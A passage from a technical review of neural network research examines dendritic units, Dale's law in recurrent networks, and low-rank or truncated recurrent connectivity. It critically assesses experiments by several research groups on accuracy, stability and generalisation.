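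Correlated inputs ended up together on the outermost branches more often than expected by chance. When the researchers shuffled the excitatory connections after training, accuracy fell to about the level of the linear classifier, and shuffling the inhibitory ones reduced it to chance. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling destroys all the learned connectivity along with the clusters, so it cannot show that clustering itself is necessary.

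Jones and colleagues also removed shunting, the threshold-like nonlinearity and the rewiring in turn, and each removal lowered accuracy towards chance. However, they had chosen the slope and threshold of the nonlinearity to suit the complete seven-compartment model, which puts the reduced versions at a disadvantage. The experiment is good evidence that branches suit data whose classes differ only in their correlations. It doesn't show how often ordinary datasets have that structure, because they designed their data to have no other signal.

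### Dendritic networks trained by equilibrium propagation

Most of the networks in these studies learn by backpropagation. Kubo (2026), in *Dendritic Neural Networks with Equilibrium Propagation*, instead used equilibrium propagation, which may be closer to what brains can do. The network first settles into a stable state for a given input. A weak signal then nudges its outputs towards the correct answer. In Kubo's version, a second signal also nudges them away from it. The network settles again after each nudge, and the difference between the resulting states determines how the weights change.

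Each of Kubo's dendritic units had eight branches for input from the layer below and two for feedback from the layer above. On MNIST, the dendritic and ordinary networks performed about equally well. On Kuzushiji MNIST, dendrites raised accuracy from 88.5 to 90.0 per cent, and the same dendritic design reached 91.9 per cent when trained with a form of backpropagation. Kubo also reports a gain on Fashion MNIST, to 88.5 per cent. On all three datasets, the dendritic networks needed more epochs than the ordinary ones to reach their best accuracy.

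Kubo suggests that the slower learning may act as a regulariser, but the dendritic network may simply benefit from having more weights. Eight branches that each connect to half of the layer below give a unit about four times as many incoming weights as an ordinary one, and the comparison did not match the number of weights. The two kinds of network also used different learning rates on the harder datasets. On Fashion MNIST they used different activation functions as well, because the dendritic network's function made the ordinary network unstable. A wider ordinary network with as many weights as the dendritic one would show how much of the 1.5-point gain on Kuzushiji MNIST comes from the branches.

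## Training experiments with separate excitatory and inhibitory units

Song, Yang and Wang showed in 2016 that RNNs could learn tasks from animal experiments under Dale's law, but such networks gained a reputation for learning badly. Li and colleagues say the problem is well known among people who train these networks but rarely discussed in print. The usual explanation was that fixing the signs of the weights rules out too many solutions. This explanation seemed to gain support when Cornford and colleagues built feedforward DANNs, whose net weights can take either sign, and found that they learned as well as ordinary networks. Later experiments traced most of the drop in performance to the starting weights instead.

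### How much the sign rule costs

Li and colleagues trained ordinary RNNs, column-signed ColEI networks and recurrent DANNs on four tasks:

- In the adding problem, a network of 10 units reads 20 random numbers and outputs the sum of the two marked ones.
- In sequential MNIST, three layers of 100 units receive a handwritten digit one row at a time and name it after the last row.
- In the Penn Tree Bank task, three layers of 500 units predict the next word of newspaper text.
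- In an object recognition task, 1,000 units see a picture for a single step and have to retain it for five steps before naming one of eight categories.

The DANNs learned about as well as the ordinary RNNs. The ColEI networks did worse on all four tasks, and their results varied more between random starts. They did not match the best ordinary networks at any initial spectral radius tested. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient at each training step, helped them far more than it helped the others, which suggests that exploding gradients contributed to their poor results.

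On sequential MNIST, the ColEI networks' error was 2.3 percentage points higher than the ordinary RNNs'. To see how much of this gap came from the sign rule, Li and colleagues let the weights of a ColEI network change sign during training, which reduced the error by about 1 point, with an uncertainty as large as the reduction. They also froze the sign of every weight in an ordinary RNN, which raised the error by 0.7 points, less than a third of the gap. This tests the effect of preventing weights from crossing zero, but it does not impose Dale's law, because each unit keeps its mixture of positive and negative outgoing weights.

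### Swapping the singular values

The rest of the gap had to come from the networks' initial weights. Li and colleagues split each initial weight matrix into its singular values and singular vectors, then built hybrids that combined the singular vectors of one kind of network with the singular values of the other. They compared eight kinds of network, covering every combination of the two sets of singular vectors, the two sets of singular values, and weight signs that were either frozen or free to change.

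Giving an ordinary RNN the singular values of a ColEI network raised its error by 1.5 points. Giving the ColEI network the ordinary RNN's singular values lowered its error by about 2 points, though with an uncertainty of 1 point even after 30 random starts. For the ordinary RNN, the two increases in error add up to 0.7 + 1.5 = 2.2 points, almost exactly the original gap. Swapping singular values had similar effects on the object recognition task. The swap did not significantly change how closely excitation and inhibition cancelled, so a better balance is unlikely to explain the improvement.

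After the swap, the improved network generally no longer obeys Dale's law at initialization. In a ColEI matrix, the largest singular value comes mostly from the average weights, which keep each column on one side of zero. Shrinking that value lets the random part of the matrix dominate, so the columns will generally contain both signs. The experiment explains why ColEI networks learn badly, but it does not show that a column-signed network can have the singular values of an ordinary one. Li and colleagues leave the search for a better column-signed initialization to future work.

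### Predicting performance before training

Li and colleagues turn this finding into a diagnostic with the entropy introduced earlier, which is 1 when all the singular values are equal. They divide each singular value σ_i by the sum of all N of them to get a share s_i, and the normalised entropy is

H = −(1/log N) Σ s_i log s_i.

In a network of four units with one singular value of 10 and three of 1, the largest value has a 0.77 share of the total, the others have 0.08 each, and H is about 0.57. In a network of 100 units with one singular value of 10 and 99 of 1, H is about 0.97, because the largest value is a small part of the total.

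In larger ColEI networks, the largest singular value grew, yet the entropy rose and the networks learned better. This result matches the example, and the largest singular value alone would not predict it. Li and colleagues suggest that a large network has many directions with small singular values, so activity amplified at one step is likely to rotate into a direction in which it shrinks at the next.

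Reducing the proportion of inhibitory units also lowered the entropy and raised the error. This is a problem for modellers who want to match the cortex's ratio of about four excitatory neurons to one inhibitory neuron. DANNs kept an entropy of about 0.95 and learned well even with a single inhibitory unit.

Size and entropy usually rise together, so Li and colleagues also compared small ColEI networks with a balanced ratio to larger ones with few inhibitory units. The small networks had higher entropy and performed better, so size alone does not explain the link between entropy and performance. The same trends appeared in object recognition and language modelling. This link is still a correlation across designs, and the swap provides stronger causal evidence.

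### Clipping, then pruning

Another approach keeps the column-signed design and its clipping, and adds pruning. In *Constructing Biologically Constrained RNNs via Dale's Backprop and Topologically-Informed Pruning*, Balwani, Wang and colleagues (2025) first train a dense E/I network. They then remove connections with a random rule that favours keeping the large ones, until the wiring matches a chosen pattern, and retrain the remaining weights. They report that the resulting networks match unconstrained RNNs, and use them to model recordings from the mouse visual cortex.

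Balwani and colleagues also prove that their method converges quickly, but the proof assumes that the best weights already have the signs the modeller imposed. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether Dale's law reduces performance on a task whose best weights have other signs.

The 2025 preprint's proof also relies on a lemma that is not true in general, which states that ordinary gradient descent never changes a weight's sign if the starting point and the optimum have the same signs. One counterexample has two weights, an optimum at (0.1, 0.1) and the loss ½(x² + 1.8xy + y²), where x and y are the weights' distances from the optimum. Starting from (0.1, 2) with the theorem's step size, the first step leads to (−0.8, 1), so the first weight becomes negative. Clipping then resets it to zero, which the proof does not allow for. Training still reaches the optimum in this simple case, so the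 method can work well even when the lemma fails.

### EISep on twenty tasks

EISep, a network from Wang and colleagues that learns which units excite and which inhibit, provides the strongest evidence so far that Dale's law is an advantage. In their main benchmark, a single network of 64 units learns 20 short tasks, with a cue indicating the current one. In some tasks, the network reports the direction of a noisy stimulus or the opposite direction. In others, it compares two stimuli, sometimes after a delay, or decides whether they match.

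The table shows the percentage of correct responses. Wang and colleagues tested each network with its usual starting weights, with starting weights drawn as in EISep, and with its usual starting weights rescaled to EISep's initial spectral radius. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) and Adam are standard optimisers, and DBPN is Balwani and colleagues' design.

| Network | Usual start | EISep-like start | Same spectral radius |
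|---|---|---|---|
| EISep | 97.0 | 97.0 | 97.5 |
| Ordinary RNN | 96.5 | 97.1 | 97.1 |
| DBPN | 80.6 | 85.8 | 85.6 |
| DANN, SGD | 83.4 | 62.8 | 85.4 |
| DANN, Adam | 75.0 | 65.3 | 82.0 |
| ColEI, SGD | 71.0 | 70.7 | 67.3 |
| ColEI, Adam | 61.1 | 62.3 | 78.2 |

EISep clearly beats the older E/I designs and performs about as well as the ordinary RNN, so Dale's law has no measurable effect on final accuracy on this benchmark. Wang and colleagues write that every baseline does worse than EISep when given EISep's starting weights, but they report a slightly higher accuracy for the ordinary RNN, 97.05 per cent against 96.99. With matched spectral radii, EISep leads by 0.4 points, only slightly more than the standard error of the difference.

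Matching the spectral radius also leaves a large difference in amplification. Calculated from the starting distributions, the largest singular value of a 64-unit EISep network is about 3.3, compared with about 1.3 for an ordinary Gaussian matrix with the same spectral radius. EISep trains well despite this outlier, so avoiding outlying singular values may not be essential for an E/I network.

### Whose learning rate?

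In their main comparison, Wang and colleagues trained every network with a learning rate of 0.01, which was the best rate for EISep but not for the ordinary RNN, which did best at 0.005. They also tried eight rates between 0.0001 and 0.5 to check whether the choice mattered. EISep did better than the ordinary RNN at high rates and worse at low rates, where EISep learned too slowly.

They summarise this as the width of a stable zone, the range of learning rates (on a logarithmic scale) over which accuracy minus its standard error stays above 80 per cent. EISep's zone was wider than that of most other networks, including the ordinary RNN. The DANN trained with Adam had the widest zone, but at lower learning rates, so its poor results in the main comparison are probably due in part to a learning rate that suited EISep. The DANNs' starting weights may also have put them at a disadvantage, because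 Wang and colleagues' description of them omits the rescaling that Li and colleagues use to make inhibition cancel the average recurrent input.

Learning rates are not directly comparable between the two designs either. About half of EISep's connections start at zero and stay there. Adam moves each remaining weight by a similar amount, so the same learning rate changes the whole matrix about 1.4 times less than in an ordinary RNN. This could explain part of the shift in the best rate from 0.005 to 0.01 even if Dale's law has no stabilising effect. The width of the stable zone is better evidence of such an effect, because rescaling the learning rate would move the zone without widening it.

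Other measurements suggest that the gain in stability is real. EISep had smaller gradients and fewer sudden jumps in the loss, and its excitation and inhibition cancelled more closely. EISep and the ordinary RNN started with the same spectral radius, which grew during training to 2.8 in EISep and 6.9 in the ordinary RNN. A low spectral radius did not guarantee success, though, since the DANN trained with SGD ended at 1.0 with much lower accuracy.

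Wang and colleagues also found that EISep's lead over the ordinary RNN grew in larger networks, because the ordinary RNN got worse as units were added. Larger networks often need lower learning rates, so this trend would be more convincing if the learning rate had been tuned separately for each size.

EISep's advantage over the ordinary RNN was much smaller on conventional supervised tasks. Wang and colleagues tested sequential MNIST, a harder version of the adding problem, and a task in which the network ranks five numbers. EISep still beat most earlier E/I designs and did relatively well at high learning rates. Their explanation for the smaller advantage is that restricting the weights limits what the network can compute, while the stability it adds helps little when training is already stable.

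### Learning tasks in sequence

To make training less steady, Wang and colleagues presented four of the 20 tasks one after another: Go, Anti, Delay Go and Delay Anti. In Go, the network chooses the stronger of two signals, and in Anti it chooses the weaker. The delay versions add a silent period before the response. Each task lasted 200 training steps, and the whole sequence ran ten times.

The ordinary RNN quickly lost its accuracy on earlier tasks, both at its own best learning rate and at EISep's, while EISep retained more. When each network used its best rate, EISep also outperformed most of the other E/I designs. Training the two Go tasks consecutively and then the two Anti tasks made learning harder, but EISep still outperformed the ordinary RNN.

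These best rates came from the earlier experiment, where the network learned all the tasks together. Learning tasks in sequence may require a lower learning rate, because smaller updates overwrite less of what the network has already learned. EISep forgets less at two reasonable settings, but tuning each network for sequential learning could narrow the difference. The experiment is also easier than many tests of forgetting, since every task returns nine times and a cue always identifies it.

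To look for an explanation, Wang and colleagues compared the gradients of different tasks. Training on one task tends to help another when their gradients point in similar directions, and harms it when they point in opposite directions. In EISep, the gradients for Go and Delay Go were similar, while those for Go and Anti were nearly perpendicular, so training on either Go or Anti had little immediate effect on the other. In the ordinary RNN, the gradients were about equally similar for both pairs of tasks.

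They then took the change in EISep's weights between Delay Go and Delay Anti and added it to a network that had just learned Go. As they added a larger multiple of this change, the network's behaviour shifted from Go towards Anti. This did not work in the ordinary RNN. This experiment is stronger evidence than the gradient comparison because it tests how changing the weights affects behaviour. It shows that EISep uses related weight changes for related tasks, although it doesn't establish that this is why EISep forgets less.

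### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards for its own actions, so its training data change as its behaviour changes. Wang and colleagues used a method with two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. In Lunar Lander, the actor fires a spacecraft's engines to land it gently. In HalfCheetah, it controls the joints of a simulated running robot. For this task, both kinds of network used LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gates that control what they store.

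Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates for the actor and three for the critic. The table shows each design's average reward at the best of the nine combinations.

| Design | Lunar Lander | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actor and critic | 20 | 1,687 |
| EISep actor, ordinary critic | 10 | 2,020 |
| Ordinary actor, EISep critic | 103 | 4,332 |
| EISep actor and critic | 134 | 3,871 |

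These are by far the largest gains for Dale's law in the study, and they did not result from choosing the best learning rates. In both tasks, an EISep critic with an ordinary actor scored higher than an ordinary actor and critic at all nine learning-rate combinations, although one Lunar Lander difference was only 0.02. In HalfCheetah, the EISep critic's lead was at most 200 points at its lowest learning rate and more than 600 points at every higher rate.

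The search was still too narrow to find each design's best performance. On Lunar Lander, the ordinary networks did best at the lowest learning rates tested for both actor and critic, so even lower rates might have helped them. On HalfCheetah, the ordinary networks and the networks with an EISep critic did best at the highest rates tested. Wang and colleagues also chose the best combination using the same test rewards they report, which slightly inflates every design's results. Each reported reward is an average over 20 episodes from each of five training runs. The standard errors appear to treat those episodes as independent, so they probably understate how much the results would vary with new training runs.

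No design reached 200, the score that counts as solving Lunar Lander, so EISep improved a training setup that was not working well. When Wang and colleagues removed the recurrence, the ordinary network improved and EISep's lead shrank, which suggests that unstable recurrent training caused much of the original difference. Gradient clipping is a standard remedy for this instability, but the published training settings do not list it. Comparing EISep with ordinary networks trained with gradient clipping would test whether it offers more than this simpler fix.

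The benefit also depended on whether Wang and colleagues applied the constraint to the actor or the critic. On Lunar Lander, an EISep actor with an ordinary critic did worse than the all-ordinary design in six of the nine combinations. They conjecture that the critic gains more because it learns partly from its own predictions, so its errors can feed back into its training, while the actor needs flexibility. This fits the small effect on supervised tasks, where no such feedback exists.

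EISep's ability to stabilise training also has limits. Its units normally use softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, as their activation function. With ReLU instead, reinforcement learning had persistent gradient explosions and did not converge.

### Which part of EISep helps?

EISep combines Dale's law with particular starting weights, many zero-weight connections and signs that can change. Wang and colleagues varied these features separately. The model in the last row was made by changing an ordinary RNN rather than by removing something from EISep.

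| Variant | 20 tasks learned together | Sequential tasks and Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| Signs fixed at random | About the same | Worse |
| ColEI-style starting weights | About the same accuracy, but a narrower stable zone | Worse |
| DBPN-style starting weights | Worse on most measures | Worse |
| Absolute values instead of ReLU for the weights | 93 per cent instead of 97 | Worse |
| A separate sign for every weight | Worse, especially on matching and delayed decisions | Worse |
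| Ordinary RNN with EISep-like starting weights | Tied in the accuracy table, worse in the sweep of learning rates | Worse |

On the harder problems, an ordinary RNN with similar starting weights performed worse than EISep, so the starting weights alone do not explain the results. Sparsity does not explain them either. Wang and colleagues penalised the sizes of an ordinary RNN's weights until it had about as many near-zero connections as EISep, but it still forgot more and trained less steadily. In reinforcement learning, even very strong penalties did not make the ordinary RNN as sparse as EISep.

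Replacing ReLU with absolute values keeps Dale's law but removes the many zero connections. With this change, accuracy fell mainly on two tasks that require the network to compare directions across a delay, and the spectral radius grew without leveling off. So the sparsity seems to help when combined with Dale's law, even though much of it comes from how EISep stores its weights.

The version with a separate sign for every weight bears most directly on Dale's law. Like EISep, it uses positive connection strengths and learns the signs by the same method, but it lets a unit excite some targets and inhibit others. It was as sparse as EISep but did worse on all three kinds of test. Wang and colleagues conclude that giving each neuron a single sign is a better inductive bias than a more flexible rule.

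That conclusion is plausible, but the two versions also differ in how they learn. EISep has to learn 64 signs, while the alternative has to learn 4,096. In the alternative, each sign also receives its own random noise during training and gets information from one connection instead of a unit's entire output. The alternative may therefore do worse because its signs are harder to learn. Fixing the signs at random in both versions would separate the effect of the sign pattern from the difficulty of learning it.

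Sign changes during training complicate the biological interpretation. On the 20 tasks, most signs settled within the first quarter of training, and a network that started with another EISep network's final signs did as well as EISep. On Lunar Lander, fixing good signs from the start was no better than fixing random ones, and both were much worse than EISep. Freezing the signs partway through training also reduced performance on Lunar Lander and the sequential tasks.

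On these harder problems, much of EISep's advantage depends on letting units switch between excitation and inhibition for a long time, which mature cortical neurons do not do. EISep obeys Dale's law at every step, but its best results are evidence for a more flexible form of the law than the one the adult brain follows.

### Noise in the connections

Haber and Schneidman tested whether Dale's law protects a network from another kind of disturbance, small random changes in its weights. They used random ten-neuron networks, as in their comparison of behaviour, and weight sizes followed the same distribution with and without the constraint. This suits the question because a difference in weight sizes would itself change how sensitive a network is.

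Each network's sensitivity to small weight changes was measured for each stimulus by calculating how sharply the spike pattern would change if each weight moved slightly, then adding the results over all the weights. The average total was lower for the constrained networks for 98 per cent of 1,000 stimuli, though this percentage does not show how large the advantage was.

For 84 per cent of the stimuli, the constrained networks' responses were more sensitive than those of the unconstrained networks to small changes in the neurons' biases, which set how readily each neuron fires. Haber and Schneidman see this as useful for learning, because a network could adapt by adjusting its neurons while remaining insensitive to noise in its synapses. But it also means that Dale's law does not make a network robust in general, since drift in a neuron's excitability is likely to disrupt a constrained network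 more.

One experiment trained ten-neuron networks to reproduce spike patterns recorded from ten neurons in a monkey's prefrontal cortex. In one version, each neuron could adjust only three numbers: a scale for its incoming weights, a scale for its outgoing weights, and its bias. The network then had 30 numbers to learn instead of 90 separate connections. Networks with and without separate excitatory and inhibitory units both did better when they could adjust every connection. With only the 30 numbers, the networks with separate units matched the recordings more closely than those without.

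The noise result comes from small random networks that had not learned a task. Training can enlarge particular connections and create directions of strong amplification, so a trained E/I network might behave differently. The calculation also covers only noise in the weights, so it provides little evidence about the effects of noisy inputs or changes in the task.

### Learning rules that obey Dale's law

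A biological version of backpropagation would violate Dale's law, partly because its error signals can be positive or negative. Two methods from 2026 bring the learning process closer to obeying the law. In *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint*, Abel and Ullman replace each ordinary unit with a small circuit that has two outputs, called On and Off. With inputs of 5 and 3, the On output is 2 and the Off output is 0. If the inputs are swapped, On is 0 and Off is 2. Inhibitory cells inside the circuit perform the subtraction, so no neuron needs negative activity.

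The error signals use pairs of non-negative activities in the same way. One group of neurons increases a weight, another decreases it, and the difference between their activities determines the change. Abel and Ullman prove that this gives exactly the same updates as backpropagation if the feedback weights match the forward weights. In practice, an approximate match was enough, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 56.5 to 41.7 per cent when the two sets of weights started almost perpendicular to each other.

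On MNIST, the paired network was about as accurate as ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, it reached 56.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 54.1 for an ordinary network with one neuron in place of each pair and 55.5 for one with the same number of neurons. The gap was larger on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The paired network reached 42.3 per cent there, and the equally wide ordinary network reached 37.1.

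The same paired network reached 56.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 when trained with ordinary backpropagation, so the learning rule did not produce the gain. The pairing more likely did, because the Off output preserves the size of a negative sum, which an ordinary ReLU unit sets to zero. Paired outputs do not require each neuron to have a fixed sign, so the result is weak evidence for Dale's law as an inductive bias. It does show that a network can obey the law in both its activity and its training without losing accuracy.

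*Diffusing Blame* (2026) uses a simpler error signal that reaches every layer without passing back through a copy of the forward weights. With separate excitatory and inhibitory streams, this method reached 96.7 per cent accuracy on MNIST and 61.7 per cent on CIFAR-10. In reinforcement learning, it was competitive with direct feedback alignment, an established alternative to backpropagation that sends errors to each layer through fixed random weights.

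## Experiments that limit or remove rank in recurrent networks

Two studies that intervened on rank at different times reached seemingly contradictory results about generalisation. Tumma, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control*, limited the rank of game-playing networks before training and found that these networks often coped better with disturbed images than full-rank networks did. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained full-rank networks and then removed part of the wiring. They found that a trained network needed much of its high-rank wiring to stay accurate at unfamiliar speeds.

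### Training at low rank

Tumma and colleagues used imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's actions. The experts were reinforcement-learning agents that played two Atari games, Seaquest and Alien, or controlled the simulated robot HalfCheetah. Each network was trained on 100 recorded episodes and then played the game or controlled the robot itself. This is harder than predicting the expert's next action in a recording, because every mistake changes the inputs the network receives next.

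The researchers compared standard RNNs, LSTMs, GRUs (a simpler gated design) and closed-form continuous-time networks (CfCs), in which a gate blends two ordinary recurrent updates. All had 64 units. Their recurrent matrices had rank 1, 5, 16, 27 or 64, and some networks also had 20, 50 or 80 per cent of their recurrent connections removed at random. Only the networks that kept all their connections had truly low rank, because deleting random entries from a low-rank matrix usually raises its rank.

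At test time in the Atari games, each frame had a 10 per cent chance of being disturbed by blurring, brightening, darkening, added noise or blanking out of the centre. The table shows each network's reward divided by the expert's, both measured under these disturbances. These networks kept all their connections.

| Network | Seaquest, rank 5 | Seaquest, full rank | Alien, rank 5 | Alien, full rank |
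|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC | 1.12 | 1.28 | 1.10 | 0.44 |
| LSTM | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Standard RNN | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| GRU | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

The rank-5 network did better than the full-rank network in seven of the eight comparisons. Across all four reduced ranks, the low-rank network did better in 24 of 32. On undisturbed games, rank 5 did better in only four of eight, so its advantage seems to be limited to disturbed games. On HalfCheetah, which had its own set of disturbances, full rank did better in 11 of 16 comparisons, but no difference reached 0.08.

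Tumma and colleagues conclude that low-rank CfCs with few missing connections are the most robust networks in Seaquest, but the full-rank CfC with every connection scored highest there, at 1.28. Individual scores are unreliable because each averages only three training runs, so the overall pattern is better evidence than any one of them. For example, rank-16 CfCs scored 1.05 on Alien with 20 per cent of their connections removed and 0.30 with 50 per cent removed. The published standard errors are only a few hundredths, so they were probably calculated by treating episodes from the same trained network as independent.

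The study also controls well for the number of parameters. A rank-16 matrix stores 2 × 64 × 16 = 2,048 numbers, the same as a full-rank matrix with half its connections removed. Ranks 5 and 27 roughly match full-rank matrices with 80 and 20 per cent removed. In the two Atari games, the low-rank network did better in 19 of these 24 matched comparisons, worse in three and tied in two. Having fewer parameters therefore does not explain the advantage.

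### Why low rank might filter out disturbances

Tumma and colleagues explain the result through singular values. If a disturbance changes the network's activity by a vector e of length 1, the recurrent weights W turn this into a change of We at the next step. Before training, the full-rank matrix has 64 singular values of 1, so We also has length 1. The rank-5 matrix keeps five of those values and sets the rest to zero, so it passes on only the part of e that lies along five directions. For a random disturbance, that part has a typical length of √(5/64) ≈ 0.28.

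Measurements of the trained networks fit this explanation. Lowering the rank reduced the number of dimensions that recurrent activity occupied, while removing connections increased it.

But the calculation covers only one step, and a low-rank matrix discards useful information just as it discards noise. The calculation also doesn't separate the effect of low rank from that of weak recurrence. The rank-5 matrix starts with a spectral radius of about 0.28, so the network's memory fades quickly. Tumma and colleagues argue that this can help in these games, where successful agents often use only the last few frames. A full-rank starting matrix multiplied by 0.28 would have the same spectral radius and shrink every disturbance to 0.28 of its size. The study doesn't include this control, which would show whether low rank has any effect beyond weakening the recurrence.

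Singular values can also mislead when a disturbance lasts. Suppose the recurrent wiring feeds back activity along one direction with a factor of −9 and does nothing in other directions. Its singular value there is 9, which suggests strong amplification. But with the leak from the continuous-time equation, a constant disturbance s along that direction makes the activity x settle where −x − 9x + s = 0, at a tenth of s. In any other direction, the activity would settle at s. *High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks* (2025) calls this kind of effect "low-rank suppression" and reports that common features of brain wiring, including modularity and spatial structure, promote it. Low-rank wiring may therefore protect the directions that are vulnerable according to the one-step argument.

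### How much rank a task needs

*Low-rank passthrough neural networks* (2016) gives an early example of a rank limit that was too tight. On a sequence-copying task, a purely low-rank GRU did not converge unless it had more parameters than the fully connected version. Adding a diagonal matrix to the low-rank one led to fast convergence. The diagonal connects each unit to itself, which restores high rank while adding only one parameter per unit. Rank mattered much less on a version of sequential MNIST with scrambled pixels. A GRU with 128 units at rank 24 and one with 512 units at rank 4, each with about 20,000 parameters, reached accuracies within about a percentage point of each other.

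*Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (Gu, Su and colleagues, 2026) studied networks in which inhibition divides each unit's input. The networks had to remember an angle over a delay in one task and update an angle by adding up angular velocities in another. The researchers measured effective rank as the number of singular values needed to account for 99 per cent of the sum of all the squared singular values. On the updating task, networks with 256 units had an effective rank of 35 to 38 without any rank limit, while GRUs and LSTMs of the same size had over 240. A version with subtractive inhibition fell in between, but its effective rank also grew slowly with network size, so division explains only part of the reduction in rank.

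Gu and colleagues then limited the recurrent matrices of a 128-unit network to rank 8, 16, 24 or 32. At every limit, the trained networks used an effective rank of about 4 for updating an angle and about 2 for remembering one. They were slightly less accurate than networks with no limit. In the memory task, networks limited to rank 32 trained more slowly and erratically than those limited to rank 8. Networks that stored each matrix directly trained well at full rank, so the difficulty probably comes from storing a matrix as a product of two others, which gives training many equivalent ways to write the same weights. These experiments show that limiting rank can reduce accuracy only slightly when the limit is high enough for the task, but they do not test whether it helps under distribution shift.

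Low rank can also make large networks easier to train. In *Learning rate collapse prevents training recurrent neural networks at scale*, Kurtkaya, Harmanli and colleagues found that the highest learning rate at which an RNN can train is inversely proportional to its number of units. They used low-rank networks as a proof of principle that this problem can be eased. If a low-rank and a full-rank network are trained at the same learning rate, the low-rank one might therefore do better only because that rate is too high for the other. Tumma and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing among three learning rates.

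Arora and Pillow (2025), in *Efficient Training of Minimal and Maximal Low-Rank Recurrent Neural Networks*, address the different problem of building a low-rank RNN that follows a known set of equations. They treat the units as a set of random nonlinear functions and find weights that combine them into the required dynamics. The resulting networks were more accurate than networks of similar size trained with backpropagation, and took much less time to train. In the title, "minimal" refers to the fewest units that can produce the dynamics and "maximal" to infinitely many. The work makes low-rank models more practical, but it does not compare them with full-rank networks on unfamiliar inputs.

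### Clamping activity in a trained navigator

Hawes and Nolan trained an agent to find a reward zone between positions 95 and 105 on a virtual track 200 units long. At each step, the agent either stops or moves forward by a random amount, which it receives as a speed signal on the next step. A cue marks the zone on half of the trials. On the others, the agent has to add up its speeds to work out where it is, a process called path integration. Mice can learn a similar task.

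The main agent had 512 recurrent ReLU units with no limit on rank, and it learned by reinforcement learning. It still stopped in the right place when the researchers halved or doubled the speeds, so it was tracking distance instead of time. They trained 162 variants, using three random starts for each of 54 combinations of network size, activation function and number of other layers. About half learned the task well enough to analyse.

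Hawes and Nolan described the agent's activity using principal components, perpendicular patterns of activity ordered by how much of its variation they explain. The first two tracked the agent's position. To test whether the agent used them to act, they developed a low-dimensional activity clamp. At every step, the clamp converts the activities of all 512 units into component values, replaces the chosen values and converts the result back into unit activities. The altered activities feed both the output layers and the next recurrent step.

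When the researchers clamped the first two components at values that represented a place far from the reward zone, the agent did not stop anywhere on the track. It stopped everywhere when the values represented a place in or just before the zone. The agent responded to the external cue only when the clamped position was near the zone. This is strong evidence that the two components guide the agent's decisions.

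But the agent needed more than these two components. With the first four, it could track its position but performed poorly. It needed 15 to earn over 99 per cent of the reward, and more than 35 to do so at unfamiliar speeds. The sixth component accounts for only 4.1 per cent of the variation, yet clamping it at zero cut performance on uncued trials by 93 per cent. Activity stayed within its normal range during this test, so the loss probably did not come from forcing the network into abnormal states. Results were similar across 92 successfully trained variants.

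### Removing connectivity modes

Hawes and Nolan next truncated the trained recurrent matrix, which has 512 modes, each consisting of one singular value and its pair of patterns. The first two modes had singular values about five times the average of the rest, and they generated most of the activity that tracked position.

With five modes, the agent earned over 75 per cent of the reward at the training speeds. Its first stops were in the right area, but it kept stopping after passing the reward zone. It needed at least 224 modes to earn over 99 per cent.

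Truncation did more damage at unfamiliar speeds. At half speed, an agent with 128 modes earned nothing on uncued trials because it either never stopped or stopped too late. At double speed, an agent with eight modes systematically made its first stops too early, although it seemed to do well. Truncated networks needed more than 128 modes to match the full network's accuracy. They still did well on cued trials, so truncation mainly impaired path integration.

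A simplified example shows how such errors could arise. Suppose the agent's average speed in training is 2, and the leading modes add 1.2v − 0.4 to the estimated position on each step when the speed is v. At v = 2, the estimate correctly grows by 2. At v = 1 it grows by only 0.8, so the agent has travelled 125 units when its estimate reaches 100, and it stops too late. At v = 4 the estimate grows by 4.4, and the agent stops too early, at about 91 units. If weaker modes retained the latest speed and added 0.2(2 − v) on the next step, the errors would cancel at every speed.

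Hawes and Nolan found evidence for this kind of correction in the trained network. They moved the agent at a constant speed, then changed the speed for a single step. The leading modes at first moved too far or not far enough, but returned to the correct values one step later. When they cut the network to rank two just before this correction, the error remained. Keeping four modes reduced the error, but matching the full network required more than 224 modes. This is a better test than running a truncated network for a whole trial, because the network's activity is still normal when it reaches the step where the correction occurs.

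The researchers also cut connections within and between modes. Removing either of the first two modes' feedback to itself reduced uncued reward to zero, while doing the same to any later mode tested, from the fourth onward, had no effect. Cutting the inputs from other modes to either of the first two also quickly reduced uncued reward to zero, but cutting the inputs to later modes left it above 99 per cent. The later modes therefore matter mainly through their many weak effects on the first two, which track position.

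A second agent learned to reach rewards in a two-dimensional maze. At rank 64 it earned the maximum reward even without cues, but it took less efficient routes and tracked its position less accurately than the full network. When cut to rank two, the network again could not correct speed errors. The main truncation results come from one agent on the track and one in the maze. The 162 variants mostly support the findings about the clamp and the position signal, so it is less certain that every successful network needs as many modes.

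### The largest modes may not be the important ones

The number of modes needed also depends on the order in which an analyst keeps them. Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, trained 100-unit RNNs on two tasks. One required the network to add up whichever of two noisy signals the context made relevant, and the other to produce sine waves of different frequencies. Fewer than ten dimensions accounted for over 95 per cent of the variance in activity. Yet when the researchers kept the modes with the largest singular values, one example network needed 88 of its 100 modes and another needed 86. (The standard was lenient, since a truncated network passed with up to four times the original error.)

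Adding a mode could make a network worse. One network chose correctly in two kinds of trial with 60 modes, but made the same choice in both after a 61st was added. The added mode changed the dynamics only slightly, but it did so near the start of a trial, when a small change determined the outcome.

Krause and colleagues therefore looked for operative dimensions, the directions in the weights whose removal most changes the network's next state. They sampled more than 100 states that the network passes through during the task and found the direction with the largest effect at each one. They then combined these directions, counting those with larger effects more heavily. For the outputs of the weight matrix, the most important direction at any state is the direction of the recurrent input there.

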